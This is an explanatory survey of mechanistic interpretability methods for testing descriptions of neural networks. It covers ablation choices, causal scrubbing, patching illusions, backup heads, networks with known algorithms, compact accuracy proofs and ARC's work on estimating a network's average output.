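A network can be too large to describe even if each of its neurons is clear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9%, as in Goodfire's experiment. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons.

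This is compatible with the 200 neurons for verb agreement, because those neurons preserve only the difference between two logits, while the 286,000 have to preserve the model's predictions in general. So a description of one behaviour can be short even if a description of everything the model does on a single token is long.

The same post questions how much of the clarity in mixture-of-experts models comes from the neurons. The router sends each expert only some of the tokens, so a neuron may look specialised because it only receives similar inputs. In two such models, grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router's grouping did. The post does not include this check for the model that Goodfire used.

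testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on the texts. The post suggests testing nonsense, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get around safety training. Unexpected behaviour is most likely on such inputs, and a description that works only on ordinary text would miss it.

Neither post argues that learned features would do better. Two months before Cammarata's essay appeared, Turner and colleagues wrote that weights are generally easier to interpret between features than between neurons. But their evidence comes from one-layer models, and Cammarata's argument is largely that early small models gave a misleading picture.

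Both sides could be partly right. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to be in superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs compression more and superposition in both places would cause too much interference. If so, each neuron could be readable even if the weights between neurons contained interference, since those weights pass through the residual stream. The misleading weight from "IN" to "utions" supports the concern about weights, because it connects a token to a logit and involves no learned features.

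### Two accounts of "greater than" in GPT-2

A sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien described how GPT-2 small does this. Some neurons in its later layers raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years. The cutoff moves with the starting year, so each of these neurons contributes to a comparison that works across many inputs.

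Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes the same behaviour with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of the transcoder's features reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. It has 589,824 features, and about 79 are active at a time. Its token accuracy was 59%, so it is only a rough substitute for GPT-2's feed-forward layers.

Goodfire used the prompt with 1711 to select the most influential features, then varied the starting year from 1700 to 1799 and calculated each feature's direct effect on every possible answer. Some of the features were:

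| Feature | Starting years | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | no clear dependence | raises years above 12, and most strongly those above 60 |
| 461858 | only 6 to 14 | raises about 10 to 30, lowers later years |
| 349410 | only 11 | raises years around 11 |
| 399423 | odd years | raises even years, lowers odd ones |
| 402486 | only below 27 | raises early years, lowers later ones |

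None of these features compares two years the way Hanna and colleagues' neurons do. Feature 425104 raises the logit of 62 even when the war began in 1790. Feature 349410 looks more like an entry in a lookup table, and feature 402486 pushes the logits in the wrong direction. The neuron account gives a shorter rule than the feature account, which needs many special cases that only together favour later years. But the transcoder revealed patterns with no clear counterpart in the neuron account, such as the preference for even numbers, and it found relevant units without the laborious interventions of the original study.

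The difference may not come entirely from the units, however. Hanna and colleagues selected neurons using many prompts, whereas Goodfire selected features using one. A procedure that uses only 1711 will naturally find features that specialise in 11. Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The features' effects on the logits also didn't always match the texts that activated them most strongly. For example, feature 349410 responded to many numbers in ordinary text. Goodfire reports no experiments that remove the features, so it is unclear how much GPT-2's own computation depends on the patterns they describe.

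## Testing a description by changing the network

Interventions can show whether a network relies on the parts that a description names, such as Goodfire's year features. The experimenter changes something inside the network and checks whether the output responds as the description implies. The main tests are listed here from least to most strict:

| Test | Expected result | A wrong description can still pass if |
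|---|---|---|
| Remove everything that supposedly doesn't matter | Behaviour stays the same | it also includes parts that do nothing |
| Remove the parts that supposedly matter | Behaviour breaks down | it names the right parts but gives them the wrong functions |
| Replace a part with its formula | Behaviour stays the same | the formula fits the part's output without explaining how the part produces it |
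| Swap activations between inputs that the description treats as equal (causal scrubbing) | Behaviour stays the same | it confuses two properties that always occur together in the test data |

Published work shows the weakness of the first test. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits and reported that removing 20% of the connections from two of them made little difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore counts only a combination of results, including success on new examples, as strong evidence.

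### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

To remove a part, the experimenter has to replace its activation with other values. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a set of inputs, and resampling ablation uses the part's activation on another input, chosen at random.

In activation patching, the experimenter chooses the other input deliberately. For example, they can run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", store one part's activation, and paste it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that part probably helps recall where landmarks are.

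The three kinds of ablation can have very different effects. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, and later layers use the difference. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure what an ablation does to such a signal with the formula

dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

where v is the value written in, m is the midpoint between the two normal values, and Δ is the value on the opposite kind of statement minus the value on this one. A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the opposite signal.

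| Ablation | Value written | Dose on a true statement | Dose on a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampling | 3 or 1 | 1 or −1 | −1 or 1 |

In this case, zero ablation makes every statement look more false than a normal false statement does, so it doesn't remove the signal. On false statements, it strengthens the correct signal.

Zero ablation also removes any constant that later parts depend on. In the modulo-113 network, for example, zeroing the constant vector x₂ before it reaches the neurons raised the loss to 19.1. Mean or resampling ablation would change nothing, because it would replace x₂ with the same value. The choice between zero and mean ablation matters much less for the direct path around the neurons, where Nanda and colleagues measured a loss of 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ with zeros and 7.25 × 10⁻⁷ with averages.

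Mean ablation can set an activation to a value that no input produces. The numbers 0 to 112 lie on a circle in this network's embedding, and their average is the centre, which corresponds to no number. Later parts of the network may react to such a value in ways they never do on real inputs.

Resampling ablation avoids this for a single part, but it inserts wrong information instead of just removing the right information. If the network receives another number's point on the circle, it will assign high probability to the wrong sum, and the loss can rise far above the loss from guessing. Resampling two parts independently can also create combinations that never occur together.

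In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argued for resampling because it matches what researchers usually mean when they call a part of the network unimportant. They usually mean that the part's activations carry no information about the current input that the task requires, and rarely that the network ignores those activations altogether. Resampling keeps the part's usual range of values and breaks only the link to the current input.

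### Results for the modulo-113 network

Nanda and colleagues removed and replaced several parts of the modulo-113 network. The table's last column converts each loss into a change in the right answer's lead over the wrong ones, which is about 16 logits in the original network. When the loss is this small, raising every lead by δ multiplies the loss by exp(−δ). If the change is the same for every sum, a fall in loss from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ means the lead rises by ln 3.33 ≈ 1.2 logits.

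| Change to the network | Loss | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ | +1.2 |
| Keep only the ten claimed directions in the neuron activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | +0.7 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 | – |
| Replace 433 neurons with their nine-term formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | −0.03 |
| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | +1.5 |
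| Replace the S-shaped function in attention with a straight line | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ | +0.1 |

Ten directions carry cos ω(a + b) and sin ω(a + b) for the five key frequencies. Removing them makes the network do worse than uniform guessing, which has a loss of 4.73. Removing everything else improves the network's loss. These results are good evidence that the network adds using only these directions.

The four networks that Nanda and colleagues trained from other random starting weights gave similar results. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all other frequencies lowered it from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

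The test also shows that most of what the neuron formulas miss has no effect on the answer. Each formula could miss up to 15% of its neuron's variance, but replacing all 433 neurons with their formulas hardly changed the loss. The test didn't cover the other 79 neurons, which kept their real activations. It also can't show how the neurons produce these values, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the formulas to the neurons' recorded activations.

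The same kind of ablation can detect a circuit before it affects accuracy. Nanda and colleagues repeatedly removed the key frequencies during training and measured the loss on the training examples. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the loss with these frequencies removed rose steadily, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was already relying on the key frequencies for sums it had first memorised.

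### Why a better loss is also a mismatch

An exact description would leave every logit unchanged, so the loss would stay at 2.41 × 10⁻⁷. The idealised circuit has a lower loss, so it doesn't describe the network exactly. The removed part did affect the output, by reducing the right answer's lead.

For a description of how the network adds, this mismatch is small. It matters more for predicting how confident the network is or which sums come closest to failing, because both depend on the part the description leaves out. The average loss also doesn't show which sums improved. A few sums with unusually small leads contribute most of the loss, so improving those sums can lower the average even if the lead shrinks slightly on many others.

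Redwood Research points out a related problem in language models, where some parts weaken the effect of a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply. The negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit may be an example. On test sentences where the rule does apply, these parts only make the model perform worse. A description that leaves them out therefore scores higher than it should, which can hide the absence of other parts that help. Comparing the logits directly would reveal such errors, because a change in either direction counts as a mismatch.

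### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing applies every swap that a description allows, all in the same run. Applied to the modulo-113 network and the sum 100 + 50, it would work as follows:

1. According to the description, the neurons for k = 14 pass on only cos ω(a + b) and sin ω(a + b). These are the same for every pair with the sum 37, so we replace the activations of this group with those from a random pair of this kind, such as 30 + 7.
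2. The groups for the other frequencies supposedly work independently, so each receives activations from a different pair with the same sum, such as 90 + 60.
3. Parts that supposedly don't matter, such as the direct path around the neurons, receive activations from a random pair with any sum.
4. We do the same for the inputs to each group, working back to the embedding.
5. We repeat all this for many sums and compare the average loss with the original.

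Causal scrubbing can also distinguish between similar claims. Suppose someone claimed that each neuron, rather than each group, depends only on a + b. Causal scrubbing would then take each neuron's activation from a different pair. But single neurons also contain strong waves in a alone and in b alone, which cancel only when the whole group processes the same pair. After the swaps, these waves would no longer fully cancel and would add noise to the logits. A commenter on the Redwood post reported that the published description of modular addition "held up quite well" under causal scrubbing, but gave no figures.

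Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. A score of 100% means the loss stays at its original value, and 0% means it is as high as with randomly shuffled answers. The basic claim was that three attention heads pass on everything important. Two of them check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The third checks that no closing bracket comes too early.

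Adding a claim about how the first two heads get their information gave a score of 88%, and adding one about the third head instead gave 84%. With both claims, the score was 72%, and a single run combined activations from up to 51 different inputs. A more specific description allows more swaps, so there are more ways its errors can lower the score.

The method also exposed an incomplete account of induction heads in a two-layer model. The basic two-head mechanism recovered only 35% of the performance. The score rose to 86% after Redwood Research made three changes:

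- The induction head could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.
- Its queries and values could use the first layer's output at the current position.
- Three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token received separate treatment.

A low score shows that a description is incomplete, but it is hard to tell how incomplete. Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor, later wrote in the comments, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The method can also accept wrong descriptions, because if two properties always occur together in the data, swapping by one also preserves the other. It can't test a claim that two inputs are approximately equal, because it swaps only exactly equal values.

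Shlegeris thinks the method's main contribution is its negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later. He doubts that very faithful explanations are possible for anything beyond toy models. The modulo-113 results are consistent with his view, since that network is a toy model.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

The 87% faithfulness score of the indirect-object circuit holds only under the conditions that Wang and colleagues chose. Miller and colleagues list six choices behind such a score:

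- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to overwrite whole parts or only connections between them;
- which values to write in;
- at which token positions to write them;
- whether to destroy the signal or restore it;
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues varied the choices for the indirect-object circuit and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. Resampled values gave lower scores than averages, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only where the circuit's specification allows. Overwriting connections at specific positions best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. This method gave a median score well over 100%, so on a typical sentence the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

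The result even depends on whether we average over sentences before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25 = 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which hides how much the circuit's accuracy varies between sentences. Miller and colleagues found that it varied a great deal.

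If the description specifies connections, the test should overwrite connections. Other choices depend on the question being asked. Zero ablation also tests how the model predicts that a name should come next, whereas averages over similar sentences preserve that information and test only how the model picks the right name. Readers can't interpret a faithfulness score without knowing these choices.

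### Patches that activate an unused path

Patching a single direction can also mislead. If v is a vector of length 1, patching along v from input A into input B gives

new activation = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show the problem with a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

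output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The number reaches the output through h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is 0 on every real input. Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the difference in h₁ activates h₂, so the patching test wrongly identifies this direction as carrying the number.

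They found the same effect in GPT-2 small. Distributed alignment search found a direction in the neurons of layer 8 that seemed to encode which name comes first. These 3,072 neurons write to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activations have no effect on the output. In the following figures, 0% means that a patch leaves the logit difference between the names unchanged, and 100% means that it removes the difference:

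| What the patch replaces | Effect |
|---|---|
| All neurons in the layer | −8% |
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that has no effect on the output | 13.5% |
| For comparison, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% |

The first row is the best evidence, because if the layer carried the order of the names to the output, replacing all its neurons should have at least as much effect as replacing one direction.

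Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute the label "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that even h₃, the true path in the small network, would fail the check in the third row. When they keep only the part of h₃'s direction that affects the output, the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5.

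The vector in this calculation has length less than 1. Rescaled to length 1, it is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the output is 5. The misleading direction leads to the same vector, so the check can't distinguish the two in this small network, because the network's output depends on only one direction. The check can be informative in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. Patching the direction flipped the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failed search rather than a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several parts usually share a signal, so one part that shifts the logit difference by almost half is important even if it rarely flips the answer. Both arguments about the size of the effect are reasonable, but a description of how GPT-2 handles real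 sentences should not include this direction, because replacing the whole layer shows that the model doesn't use the layer in this way.

The underlying problem is that patches create activations the network never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that patching single coordinates across enough pairs will eventually do this. For example, suppose natural activations lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (0.9, 0.1) and the second from (0.1, 0.9) gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the origin.

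Unnatural activations are not always harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that an earlier remedy reduces them in general without targeting the misleading ones. The paper provides cases where the misleading interventions are known, so researchers can measure how well a method detects them.

### Backup parts

Removing a part can have little effect because other parts compensate. Suppose two heads can each supply the right answer and the output uses whichever is stronger. Removing either head changes nothing, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

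Language models often compensate when a component is removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed single attention heads from Pythia-1B and measured the effects over a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, the parts of the model after the removed head partly compensated for it.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing GPT-2 small's three name movers changed the logit difference in the indirect-object task, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

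They also proved that measurements of individual parts in the intact network can't always distinguish an inactive backup from an irrelevant part. Their method therefore measures how much each head's effect grows once the name movers are gone:

growth = effect of removing the head after the name movers − effect of removing it from the intact network

Given a random known backup head and another random head, the method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact network. This measure is generous when only eight of 141 heads are backups. Average precision depends more on the top of the ranking, and on that measure the method scored 0.557 out of 1, compared with 0.098 for the intact-network method. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the backups compensate for the name movers in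 particular.

Ahmad and colleagues question whether backups switch on at all. They studied language models from four families that judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the dose of this signal and measured how much each later part contributed to the right verdict. For 68 of 81 parts, the contribution followed a straight line:

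contribution = own + γ × dose

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model, the dose is 1 and the part works against the right verdict with strength 2. When an ablation reduces the dose to 0, the part supports the right verdict with strength 1. An experimenter who only removes the signal would think that the part had become active to compensate, when the way it responds to the signal had not changed.

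The lines, fitted at three doses, predicted the contributions at doses in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. Of the ten heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit that could be tested this way, seven followed a line, and all seven had a negative γ.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but it doesn't rule out inactive backups. A head with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes nothing in the intact model and gradually takes over as the signal weakens, so it would fit both accounts. McDougall and colleagues found a second mechanism in GPT-2 besides weaker copy suppression. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend more to the right name and raise its logit.

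Compensation can't explain the frequency results for the modulo-113 network, because Nanda and colleagues removed the frequencies from the logits, and no later part of the network could compensate. In deeper networks, later parts can compensate for a removed part, so a small effect is weak evidence that the part is unimportant. One remedy is to restore the part's normal activation in a run where the signal is missing. In the example with two interchangeable heads, restoring either one would bring back the right answer.

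### Networks with known algorithms

Researchers can check whether the tests work by running them on networks whose algorithm they already know. Tracr is a compiler that produces such networks by turning a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One of its standard examples outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x".

Miller and colleagues used this network to show that even a known program doesn't determine a single correct circuit. One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only the characters' positions. These are the same for every input, so resampling changes nothing and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the positions, so by that test the connection belongs in the circuit.

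An earlier benchmark tested three automatic search methods that relied on resampling, but it used the circuit implied by zero ablation as the right answer. All three methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods' results with the circuit implied by resampling, all three had recovered it perfectly.

Compiled weights are also much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on an ordinary network. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of test networks, addresses this with networks trained to follow a known program. The training rewards a network when swapping activations has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the program, and penalizes it when parts outside the intended circuit affect the output.

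AI models can now write such networks directly. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 set the weights of transformers in code, without training, for tasks including addition, multiplication and sorting. All 26 runs on 13 such tasks produced networks that answered all 2,000 new examples correctly, often with only a few hundred parameters.

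The network for the greatest common divisor repeatedly replaces a pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)). Starting from (12, 8), this gives (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, 0), so the answer is 4. Three ReLU units are enough for each step, because |A − B| = ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A) and min(A, B) = ReLU(B) − ReLU(B − A) when A and B are nonnegative.

Mehta and colleagues tested descriptions of these networks by reconstruction. Claude described each network in at most 200 words, and a new session had to rebuild it from only the description and the task. The rebuilt networks for these tasks also answered every new example correctly, but that is weak evidence, since Claude could solve the tasks without a description. Their size is stronger evidence, because they had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for networks that Claude built without a description.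 The descriptions must therefore have conveyed much of the compact design, though two networks of similar size can compute the answer differently.

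## Testing a description by proving a bound on accuracy

Ablations and swaps test a description on particular inputs, with replacement values that the experimenter chooses, while a proof covers every input. In a compact proof, Gross and colleagues use a description of a model to derive a lower bound on its accuracy, such as "at least 95% of all inputs right". This takes much less computation than running the model on every input.

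### Length, tightness and unexplained dimensions

A proof of this kind has two parts. One is a program that reads a model's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, for any model with the same architecture. Researchers write the argument once and rerun the program for each new model. If the description doesn't fit a model, the number is still a valid lower bound, but it will be low.

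Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the program, because the argument is short compared with the list of weights. Tightness is the bound divided by the true accuracy. Judging a proof takes both figures. A program that always returns 0 gives a very short proof, but its bound is vacuous, meaning it would hold for any model. Running the model on every input gives a tightness of 1, but the proof is very long.

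The number of unexplained dimensions is the number of values one would still have to read off the model to know its behaviour, assuming the model has the structure the proof relies on.

The proof has to assume the worst about everything the description leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, because it replaces an unexplained part with the most damaging values. For example, if a neglected part can change the right answer's lead by anything from −1 to 1, the proof has to subtract 1 from the lead on every input.

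### Three proofs for the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues applied 102 proof strategies to each of their 151 models that output the largest of four numbers. Three of them show how the proofs become shorter as they use more of the description:

| Proof | Part of the description it uses | Bound (average) | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
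| Cubic | The model splits into a QK circuit, an OV circuit and a direct path, and order hardly matters | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | Also: attention rises with the number and hardly depends on the last one, and the direct path is small | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs. It treats the model as a table with 64 logits for each input, which makes 2³⁰ unexplained numbers.

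The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations. Take the input 38, 41, 40, 36 and compare the right answer, 41, with any wrong answer. The head's output is a weighted average over the four positions. Multiplying the lead of 41 by the softmax denominator, which is positive, therefore gives a sum with one term for each position:

T(38) + T(41) + T(40) + T(36)

As long as the largest and the last number stay the same, each term depends only on the number at its position, apart from small effects of the position itself. The sum is then the average of two others:

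½ [T(38) + T(41) + T(38) + T(36)] + ½ [T(40) + T(41) + T(40) + T(36)]

These belong to the inputs (38, 41, 38, 36) and (40, 41, 40, 36). If the model gets both right, both sums are positive, so it also gets (38, 41, 40, 36) right. So the proof only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The number of cases then grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴. The proof assumes the least favourable order to cover the small effects of position.

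The program also multiplies out the model's weight matrices once to get three 64 × 64 tables and two smaller ones for position. The five tables have 12,800 entries in total, or roughly 2¹⁴. Each case then needs only a softmax over four scores.

This shortcut lowers the bound because one failure can rule out many inputs. For example, if the model gets 41, 40, 40, 40 wrong, the proof can't count 41, 40, 3, 40 as correct either, even if the model gets that input right.

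The sub-cubic proof avoids checking even the 64³ combinations by using facts about how the head behaves. A number that is 5 less than the largest gets only about 0.2% as much attention as the largest, so its exact value matters little. The program therefore groups all numbers far enough below the largest and assumes that each has the most harmful OV effect in the group. Similarly, it finds the direct path's worst effect for any last number and uses it for all of them. Both steps take little compute, but they lower the bound to about 0.70.

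### The "mean plus difference" trick

The sub-cubic bound would be only 0.349 without one more trick. The trick applies when two contributions to the right answer's lead, f(x, y) and g(y, z), share the variable y. The proof needs the smallest possible value of f + g, but trying every combination of x, y and z would take too long.

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest f | 10 | 3 |
| Values of g for the two values of z | 0 and 2 | 8 and 12 |
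| Mean of g | 1 | 10 |
| Smallest f plus the mean of g | 11 | 13 |
| Lowest deviation of g from its mean | −1 | −2 |

The simplest method adds the smallest f to the smallest g, which gives 3 + 0 = 3. But f is 3 only when y = 2, and g is 0 only when y = 1, so this combination can't occur. The true minimum is 10 + 0 = 10.

The mean of g depends only on y, so the trick is to move it from g to f. The smallest value in the fourth row is then 11 and the smallest in the last row is −2, so the bound is 11 − 2 = 9. If another part of the model could lower the lead by 5, the bound from the first method would fall to −2 and the input would count as a failure. With the trick, the bound would fall only to 4, which still proves the answer right. The trick works well when g varies a lot with y and little with z, and the mechanistic description shows where it does.

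### What a low bound says about a description

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They also tested whether a more accurate description gives a tighter bound at the same proof length. Some of their proofs replace the table of attention scores with a single term, an approximation that is more accurate when the ratio of the first singular value to the second is higher. Models with a higher ratio tended to have tighter bounds. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

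But a low bound can also come from a crude proof. One type of sub-cubic proof approximates the direct path with a simpler table and then bounds the error. For the same models and the same approximation, the average accuracy bound was 0.633 with one way of bounding the error and 0.0000034 with a cruder one. A low bound is therefore only weak evidence against a description, even though a high bound from a short proof is good evidence for it.

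### Bounding the integral in the addition neurons

The largest-of-four models have no neurons, but Yip and colleagues extended the method to the neurons of their modulo-59 networks. These neurons approximate an integral by a sum of rectangles. Yip and colleagues bounded the error of this approximation for the |z| half of ReLU, which produces the pizza algorithm's output. The relative error is this error divided by the average size of the integral, so a bound below 1 on the relative error is better than assuming that the neurons contribute nothing.

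| Key frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error, from trying every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Error bound proved from the weights | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The program sorts the neurons by phase and lays their rectangles side by side. Within a rectangle, the sum uses the curve's height at the neuron's phase φ instead of its height at each point x. The curve's slope is at most 2 in magnitude, so the two heights differ by at most 2|x − φ|. Adding up this limit over all the rectangles gives a bound on the error. This bound holds for every a, b and c, so the program goes through the neurons once and never runs the model on an input. A second term covers neurons whose output phase isn't exactly twice their input phase. At frequency 12, this term makes up roughly a quarter of the bound.

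Using more structure tightens the bound. The curve for the |z| half repeats after half a turn, so the program can overlay the two halves of the circle and make the rectangles half as wide. At frequency 12, this lowers the bound from about 0.86 to 0.70.

Most of the remaining gap comes from errors that cancel. The phases are unevenly spaced, so the rectangles are too dense in some places and too sparse in others. When the rectangles are laid side by side, one can even end up away from its own phase. In the actual sum, an excess in one place partly offsets a shortage next to it, but the bound adds the errors' absolute values. Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently. By the same formula, 116 evenly spaced rectangles of equal width would have a bound of about 0.10, so most of the looseness comes from the uneven spacing.

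In other networks, Yip and colleagues also computed bounds for the 295 frequency groups whose actual errors were small. The median bound was 47% of the integral's average size, and 99% of the bounds were below 100% of that size. The method therefore works beyond the one network, but bounds this large probably can't guarantee that the right answer has the highest logit. Yip and colleagues bounded the error of only one step and did not bound the accuracy of the whole network.

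### Why small errors compound

Cancellation is a general problem for these proofs. In the largest-of-four models, replacing the finished table of attention scores with a single term causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices that are multiplied to produce the table, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless. They could rule out the worst case only by multiplying out the matrices, the computation they wanted to avoid.

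For example, if 100 unrelated errors are each either +1 or −1, their sum is typically around 10 in size, but the worst case is 100. Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel.

Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) writes the error bound ε after layer l as

εₗ = Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + new error in layer l

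where Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If every layer can double a difference and adds a new error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 10.2. The actual error may be far smaller, because layers rarely magnify an error by the full factor.

The paper uses this formula to outline how proofs could be generated without a person writing one for each model. The method starts from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. For each neuron, the proof keeps only the feature with the strongest effect and counts the rest as error. In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes short stories, the strongest feature made up only 30% of a neuron's input on average. A training penalty raised this to 80% but also increased the reconstruction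 loss by 20%. The bounds for single feed-forward layers are informative, but the bound for the whole model is still vacuous.

### Replacing the worst case with a typical case

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones, which assume that unexplained errors are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. For the 100 errors above, a heuristic argument gives a total error of about 10 instead of 100. That figure would be wrong if training had made the errors tend to have the same sign, so it is an estimate rather than a proof.

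The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has developed this idea further. In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* set the goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights and an explanation of its structure, at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The estimate has to be "mechanistic", a term without a formal definition. The working rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimate stays close to 0 until an explanation shows why the other inputs should also give 1.

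Structure matters most for rare events. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing such a failure would take about 10¹⁸ samples, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

The main result so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a feed-forward network's average output on normally distributed inputs without running the network. They go layer by layer, tracking the activations' means, how the activations vary together, and their main departures from a normal distribution. For example, if a neuron's pre-activation is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average after ReLU is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. An estimate from 100 samples would typically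 be off by about 0.06.

For a fixed depth and a sufficiently small target error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling for the same accuracy, but it often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised the code for the hardware.

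These methods do not yet work for trained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that specific departures from a normal distribution that the method doesn't track can become important after training, so the estimator would need extra information about which ones to include. In June 2026, ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledged that ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. Even for random weights, the methods break down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC to improve them.

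Success might not produce a description that people can read. ARC expects that an explanation may be as long as the network's weights and just as incomprehensible, and that only an algorithm would use it. Gross and colleagues, by contrast, use the length of a proof to measure how well people understand a model.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

Another line of work proves that a circuit is faithful without describing what its parts compute. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) searches for circuits in small image networks. It joins each circuit and the full network into a single network, then uses verification software to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance.

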